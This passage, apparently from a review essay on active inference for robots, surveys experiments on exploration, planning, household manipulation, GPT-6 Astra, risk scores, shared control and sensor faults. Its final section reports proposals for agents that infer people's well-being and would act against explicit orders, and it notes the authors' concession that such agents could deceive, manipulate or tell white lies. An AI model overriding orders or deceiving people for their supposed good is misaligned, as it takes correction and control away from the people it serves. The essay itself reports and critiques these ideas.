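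The gap is less decisive than it looks because the agents started with different knowledge. The active inference agent's model already contained two possible layouts, one for each position of the frisbee, so after a swap it only had to infer which layout applied. The other agents had to unlearn the old position and learn the new one. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably designed Bayesian reinforcement learner might do as well. When they turned the same rewards into preferences in the unchanging game, the two Bayesian methods behaved almost identically. The experiment shows the value of a model that allows for the right kind of change, but someone has to supply that model.

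Their agents could also explore without any reward, visiting new places before returning to old ones. But when the researchers let the agents learn their preferences from experience, some that kept falling into the hole came to prefer it, and after five trials one agent went straight there. A designer who wants a curious robot to do useful work would have to keep its goals fixed.

In both of these studies, the researchers wrote the model by hand. Deep active inference instead trains neural networks to supply the model or the policy, which makes the agent somewhat harder to interpret. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues tested such an agent on four simulated control tasks in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020). Directed exploration helped it in Mountain Car, where an agent has to steer a car to a goal and gets no reward until it arrives. In Cup Catch, which also rewards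 only success, it did about as well as an agent that pursued reward alone, according to Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). In Half Cheetah, where a flat, two-legged animal has to run or flip, it did substantially better after 100 episodes than a leading algorithm that learns without a model did after the same number.

A hundred episodes is early in training for an algorithm without a model, and planners with learned models usually need less experience whatever objective they use. Moreover, the agent minimised the divergence between its predicted and preferred futures instead of expected free energy. This divergence contains the same information term, and Millidge and colleagues later recommended it as a replacement for G. In *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, Daniel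 Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021) also used it to solve Mountain Car with little training. These results support seeking information when rewards are rare, but they do not favour G over other ways of doing so.

Minimising expected free energy can also lead an agent to stay where it is. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed agents on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. It mostly settled beside one source and lived there a long time.

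The researchers compared the active inference agent with one that tries to keep as many future paths open as possible, an approach Moreno-Bote helped develop. When they tuned active inference so that both agents survived for similar periods, the active inference agent travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps and the other agent 13.3 times. Staying put was reasonable because all the hidden facts in this world concerned the food. The researchers expect active inference to explore more widely where uncertainty is more spread out. Still, a designer who wants a robot to survey a whole building cannot rely on expected free energy alone to send it into every room.

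### Too many plans

All these agents faced few choices. The number of possible plans is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps, so the cup robot, with three actions, has three one-step plans, 59,049 ten-step plans and about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans. Even the tiny FrozenLake, with four moves and a limit of 15 steps, allows more than a billion sequences.

To reduce computation, Sajid and colleagues pruned any plan whose probability fell to 1/128 of the best plan's or lower. This can discard a plan that starts badly and ends well. *Sophisticated Inference* replaces the list of complete plans with a tree of actions and observations, but an unpruned tree still grows exponentially with depth.

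Mylonas and Moreno-Bote replaced the tree with value iteration, a standard method that computes in advance the long-run score of every combination of state and belief. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the method needs a table with an entry for every combination. Their table has about 94,000 entries, covering 25 positions, 31 energy levels and a coarse grid of 11 belief values for each of the two food sources. With ten sources, the beliefs alone would need 26 billion entries. The table grows exponentially with the number of hidden facts, as the tree did with the length of the plan, and a kitchen has many hidden facts.

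Learned models avoid the table by generalising from experience, but they need training data and can be wrong in situations the data does not cover. The remaining option is hierarchy, in which a planner chooses among a few skills such as "pick" and "place" and leaves the movements to a controller. Builders of larger active inference robots have mostly used this approach.

### Tests on tasks with many steps

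An early example combines active inference with behaviour trees, which game designers and roboticists use to specify what a machine should do and in what order. In *Active inference and behavior trees for reactive action planning and execution in robotics* (2023), Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues used the tree to specify desired states, such as having a product in the gripper, rather than actions as in a conventional tree. Active inference then chose the actions to reach each state. If someone takes the product away, the robot can replan without a separate branch for that event. They tested the method on two mobile robots with arms, in simulation and in a real retail setting, and it needed fewer hand-coded nodes than a conventional tree. A person still supplied the overall plan, which kept the number of choices small.

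Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, attempted larger tasks in Habitat, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with one arm tidies a house, moves groceries in and out of a fridge, and sets a table. A high-level model tracks where the robot and the object are and selects a skill. If a grasp fails, a middle layer tries approaching from another direction. A low-level controller of the kind described in the last section moves the base and the arm together, so the robot can roll forward when its arm cannot reach.

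The system completed 66.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 54.7 per cent for the best earlier method. That method had learned seven skills by reinforcement learning, with 100 million practice steps each. Most of the gain came from setting the table (50 against 29 per cent) and handling groceries (77 against 64 per cent). The two methods were nearly equal on tidying, at 72.5 and 71 per cent.

This is the best evidence so far that an active inference system can handle a long household task without training, but it provides little evidence about expected free energy. The researchers tuned the skills by hand and gave the robot a floor map, the positions of the objects and the state of every door and drawer. The robot planned its routes with A\*, a path-finding algorithm from 1968, and the researchers left exploring an unknown house for future work. The simulator also makes grasping easy,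 since any object within 15 centimetres snaps to the gripper. The rival system carried out its skills in a fixed order, so the active inference system's ability to retry after a failure may explain much of its lead.

### The scale of robot foundation models

While this work was going on, most of robotics moved to foundation models. The most common type, the vision-language-action model, is a large neural network trained on many recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In 2026, general-purpose models began to compete with these specialised ones. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid.

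On the benchmarks, the team let Astra study any available demonstrations beforehand and usually gave it up to ten times the standard number of steps. It scored above 95 per cent on several household manipulation tests and 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a harder set of tabletop tasks. In a separate RoboDojo test under the standard step limit, π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 6.9 per cent alone, and Astra scored 15.6 per cent without demonstrations. The two together scored 54.2 per cent when Astra had demonstrations and checked each short stretch of movement that π0.5 proposed.

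No shared benchmark allows a direct comparison with the Habitat result, but Astra's results are clearly broader. Pezzato and colleagues tuned five skills for one simulated robot, whereas Astra controlled all eight real set-ups without demonstrations or robot-specific training, although people wrote instructions for it and, on one platform, scripts for grasping. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) also cites three evaluations in which Astra struggled with precise, fast or two-handed work.

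One of the real-robot trials closely resembles the cup example. A two-armed robot had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower could not see the vase's mouth. Astra moved the other arm until its camera could see the mouth, then inserted the flower. A single-armed robot, with no second close-up camera to move, failed. Expected free energy is meant to make robots look before acting, but here a general-purpose model did so without being given an explicit score for information.

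Astra's weak point is speed. It needed an average of 55 minutes of computation for RoboDojo tasks that allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team counted 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each, for a 30-second run by a simulated humanoid, with the physics paused while the model worked. The team also found that Astra located objects in unfamiliar homes 82 per cent of the time but took substantial detours, so its way of deciding where to look could be improved. The active inference arm controller from Delft is far faster, but it only moves the arm to a given target.

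Astra also loses track of things outside its current task. In a simulated flat where time kept running while the model chose its next action, it opened a fridge to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. A generative model can maintain an explicit belief about whether each door is open. But in the Habitat tests, the active inference robot did not have to infer whether the fridge was open, because the simulator supplied that information.

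## Safety, explanation and working with people

Da Costa and colleagues base their safety claim on planning with expected free energy. The robot scores each plan for risk and ambiguity before acting, so when it is uncertain, it should look for information or turn to the user. The user can also take back control.

### What "risk" measures

Expected free energy has a second form, which separates risk from ambiguity:

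G = KL[predicted outcomes || preferred outcomes] + expected ambiguity

The divergence, called the risk, measures how much the outcomes the robot predicts differ from those the designer prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about an observation that would remain even if the robot knew the true state of the world, for example because its camera is blurred. This form agrees with the earlier one because information gain is the total uncertainty about the outcome minus the ambiguity.

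Risk in this sense differs from the probability of harm, as the example of the hidden cup and the glass shows. Each plan has only one possible outcome for any given position of the cup, so ambiguity is zero and the scores consist entirely of risk. The table compares the original preferences, in which knocking over the glass has a probability of 0.001, with a version in which that probability is 0.02 and the three "seeing" outcomes (cup on the left, cup on the right, nothing) have 0.06 each.

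| Plan | Actual chance of knocking over the glass | Risk with original preferences | Risk with altered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 0 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Wait | 0 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Reach blindly | 50 per cent | 2.87 | 1.37 |

Under the original preferences, waiting has almost as much "risk" as a blind reach, even though waiting cannot break anything. The blind reach has less than half the risk of waiting under the altered preferences, but the glass is just as likely to fall as before. Planning a second step does not help, because looking and then reaching for the correct side scores 2.34, which is worse than the 1.60 for reaching blindly and having the cup in hand by the second step. The robot switches from looking to reaching when the preferred probability of knocking over the glass rises just above 0.005, and few designers could say with confidence whether that probability should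 be above or below this figure.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, argue that this kind of score makes agents cautious because it steers them away from outcomes that are improbable under their preferences. That is true, but how cautious they are depends on how improbable the designer makes those outcomes. If the designer set the probability of a broken glass to zero in those preferences, any plan with the slightest chance of breaking it would have infinite risk. Almost every real movement near a glass has some chance of breaking it, so the robot could be left with no finite scores to compare.

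### Reading the model

The best reply to this criticism is that an engineer can at least inspect the numbers and trace the robot's behaviour to them. The score for a blind reach falls by 1.50 between the two versions of the example, entirely because the penalty for knocking over the glass falls from 6.91 to 3.91. A blind reach has an even chance of knocking it over, so the score changes by half that difference. An engineer who saw the robot reach carelessly could find the penalty, correct it and run the plan again. A large neural network trained to turn images directly into movements has no single number to correct.

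However, any planner with an explicit model and a written reward function allows the same check. The check also gets harder as the model grows, because a person can read five preferences but not a table with a million entries.

Neural networks avoid the large tables, but Lanillos and colleagues concede in their survey that deep active inference gives up interpretability and guarantees about performance and convergence. Engineers can still see some of what a network has learned. For a simulated arm, the survey shows how the predicted image would change if the elbow or shoulder moved, and another network can generate pictures of the movement a robot expects to make. Such pictures help an engineer check that the network has learned the shape of the arm, but they do not explain why the robot chose one plan over another.

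In their 2024 paper, Da Costa and colleagues propose keeping models readable by building them in layers from simple parts, such as many short linear pieces that together approximate a complicated motion. They cite AXIOM, a 2025 system that uses models made of objects and learned to master arcade games within 10,000 steps. This result is encouraging for learning without a large neural network, but an arcade game has far fewer kinds of object and event than a hospital ward.

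A readable model also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the robot. The 2022 paper calls the behaviour explainable because of how the model is built, not because of any test on users. Researchers could test this by showing some people the robot's preferences and plan scores, showing others only its movements, and asking both groups to predict what it will do next. The scores might help engineers but not nurses or patients.

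### Sharing control

Da Costa and colleagues write that uncertain robots "should automatically seek advice and guidance from the user". Expected free energy does not guarantee this. The designer has to include asking as a possible plan, and the robot scores it like any other. In the cup example, a reliable answer would provide the same information gain as looking, 0.69. If the designer rated being answered as highly as seeing the cup, asking would score as well as looking. With the altered preferences, the robot would still reach without asking. A robot that is confident in a wrong model would not ask either, since its calculated uncertainty would be low.

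The user can also intervene without being asked. Chame, Ahmadi and Tani (2020), in *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity*, studied this with a virtual robot that had learned to trace seven parts of a drawing of a young macaw. A person could hold down a key and pull the robot with a mouse to make it switch to another part. The robot, which had not been trained to switch, did so by revising its belief about which part it was drawing to fit the movement the person imposed.

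The researchers analysed the trial they found most interesting, in which one person intervened eight times. Six interventions produced the intended change. In another, the person tried to move the robot to the neck, but it went to the left wing. In the remaining one, the robot did not make the change. The researchers describe this kind of shared control as negotiation, which may suit a game or a rehabilitation exercise, but someone who takes over from a robot in an emergency needs it to give way every time.

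Chame and Tani used a similar model in their experiment with the humanoid robot Torobo. They taught the robot three arm movements by guiding its arms, then had one person try to push it from one movement into another. They tested three versions of the robot, which they called rigid, moderate and flexible, and which differed in how strongly training had held the robot to its own expectations. Each version was tested three times on each of six pairs of movements, for a total of 54 trials.

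In simulation, the flexible robot adopted the requested movement with a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the moderate version and 0.47 for the rigid one. With a real person, the flexible robot's probability was only 0.25 to 0.41, because its movements became erratic and its two arms stopped matching, while the moderate version's was 0.56 to 0.71. A robot that changes its intentions easily can therefore be harder to guide, which the simulation had not shown.

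Chame and Tani also write that people seemed to need less effort with the moderate robot, but their measurements hardly support this. Averaged over all trials, the outside torque on the joints was about 1.8 newton metres for both the moderate and the rigid versions, and 2.0 for the flexible one. There was only one participant, so even that difference may mean little.

The most important part of the design for safety lay outside the active inference model. When the estimated outside torque on a joint passed a threshold, a separate PI controller, the same in all three versions, made that joint follow the push. Because this conventional controller made the robot's body yield, the experiment's evidence about active inference concerns how a robot changes its intentions. The researchers measured torque and posture, but not injuries avoided or successful handovers of control to a user.

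Lanillos and colleagues also describe a study by Ohata and Tani in which a robot and a simulated human imitated each other. When their movements conflicted, the robot either kept to its own or adopted the human's, depending on one training setting. The pairs of robots in Wirkuttis and Tani's study were also simulated.

### Recognising emotions and bodies

A robot that works with people also has to interpret them. Horii and Nagai tested their method for choosing informative signals on recordings of ten actors, not on a robot. They divided the 4,985 recorded utterances into seven signals from the hands, face and voice. The system started with one signal, chose which to examine next, and then estimated which of eight categories the speaker's emotion belonged to.

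After training on 90 per cent of the data, the system was 26.4 per cent accurate after its first choice, compared with 24.1 per cent when it chose by information gain alone and 21.3 per cent when it chose at random. From the second choice onwards, the method was no better than information gain alone. It also had no advantage for an actor absent from the training data, and a robot in a hospital would encounter unfamiliar people every day.

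With all seven signals, accuracy was only about 40 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for other systems on the same recordings. Horii and Nagai attribute the gap partly to their simpler network and say they wanted to study how the system chooses signals, not to achieve the highest accuracy. They also assumed that examining a signal uses no resources and that the person's emotion stays the same while the system does so. The result supports the idea of directing a robot's attention, but the emotion estimates are too unreliable for safety decisions.

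Robots must also tell their own bodies from other people's, and the iCub failed at this when someone held up a copy of its hand marker. According to Lanillos and colleagues, a different robot learned how its movements look, then used this knowledge in front of a mirror to gather evidence on whether each movement it saw was its own, without relying on appearance. The survey calls this ability essential for safe interaction. Recognising its own arm helps a robot avoid someone else's, but it is only part of what the robot needs to do that.

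### Failing sensors

The most concrete safety work concerns broken sensors. If a joint's encoder freezes, its reading stops matching the robot's belief, and the prediction error grows. A robot that already computes this error can use it to detect the fault. It can then set the encoder's precision to zero, so that the faulty reading no longer affects either the belief or the motors. The robot needs a second source of information to do this, such as a camera that sees the hand. An early version of this method from 2020 detected and recovered from frozen encoders and a misaligned camera on a simulated arm with two joints.

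The belief's bias towards the goal makes this alarm unreliable. In the one-joint example, a working encoder already had an error of 0.2. If the goal jumps from 1 to 2, the error doubles to 0.4 although nothing has broken. A collision that stops the arm short of the goal has a similar effect. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues explain in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) that the 2020 version avoided false alarms only because its threshold was very loose. A threshold tight enough to catch small faults would have caused many false alarms.

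Their solution was the unbiased controller, which includes the action in its model. Its error depends on the sensors, not the goal, so an engineer can set the threshold by how many false alarms are acceptable.

Later that year, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, removed the threshold. Their simulated arm continually learned the precision of each sensor, so a failing encoder gradually lost its influence. They froze the encoder of one joint eight seconds into a run. Without any protection, the arm settled in the wrong position, a compromise between the readings of the frozen encoder and the working camera, and the mean squared error of its belief about that joint was 0.0036. With precision learning, the error fell to 0.000054 and the arm reached its target.

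The group's earlier threshold method did even better, with an error of 0.000006, though it needed data collected in advance to set the threshold. It also reports the fault, which is an advantage for safety. Used alone, the learning method compensates for a broken encoder without alerting anyone, so the robot might keep working until its camera failed too. Baioumy and colleagues suggest adding a separate fault detector when a user needs to know about faults. Adding one left the error about the same. These results are useful, but they come from simulations of a two-jointed arm and cover only a few kinds of fault.

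### From safe robots to aligned agents

In his later work, Da Costa turned from robots that follow a designer's preferences to agents that infer other people's preferences. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability, under that person's own model, of what is happening. They define harm as the negative of that quantity, which is the person's surprise.

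One objection to this definition is that someone who has come to expect neglect might not be surprised by it, and so would seem to suffer little harm. Defenders can reply that in active inference a person's model contains preferences as well as predictions, so neglect is still surprising in the relevant sense. But a robot would then have to work out from someone's behaviour whether they expect something because they want it or because they are resigned to it. Da Costa and colleagues note that researchers in computational psychiatry already infer models from patients' choices, and want to give machines the same ability.

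To illustrate the idea, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Their agent scores its plans with the same two terms as before, but the only outcome that matters is another person's level of harm. It prefers less harm, and it tries to reduce its uncertainty about how the person is doing, for example by asking. It would learn the other two laws from experience, by finding that disobedience surprises people and so counts as harm, and that it can protect people only while it exists.

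The authors acknowledge that an agent that models people well could use the model to deceive or manipulate them, and that even a benevolent agent might tell white lies. The agent would plan only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it might not protect that person from a danger they cannot foresee. Agents that can represent other people's differently structured models do not yet exist, and the authors say they are "a long way" from applying the laws beyond toy examples.

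The 2022 paper promised that control could return to the user, but the agents in the 2024 paper would do what they inferred to be best for people, even against explicit orders. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore need to limit what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough.
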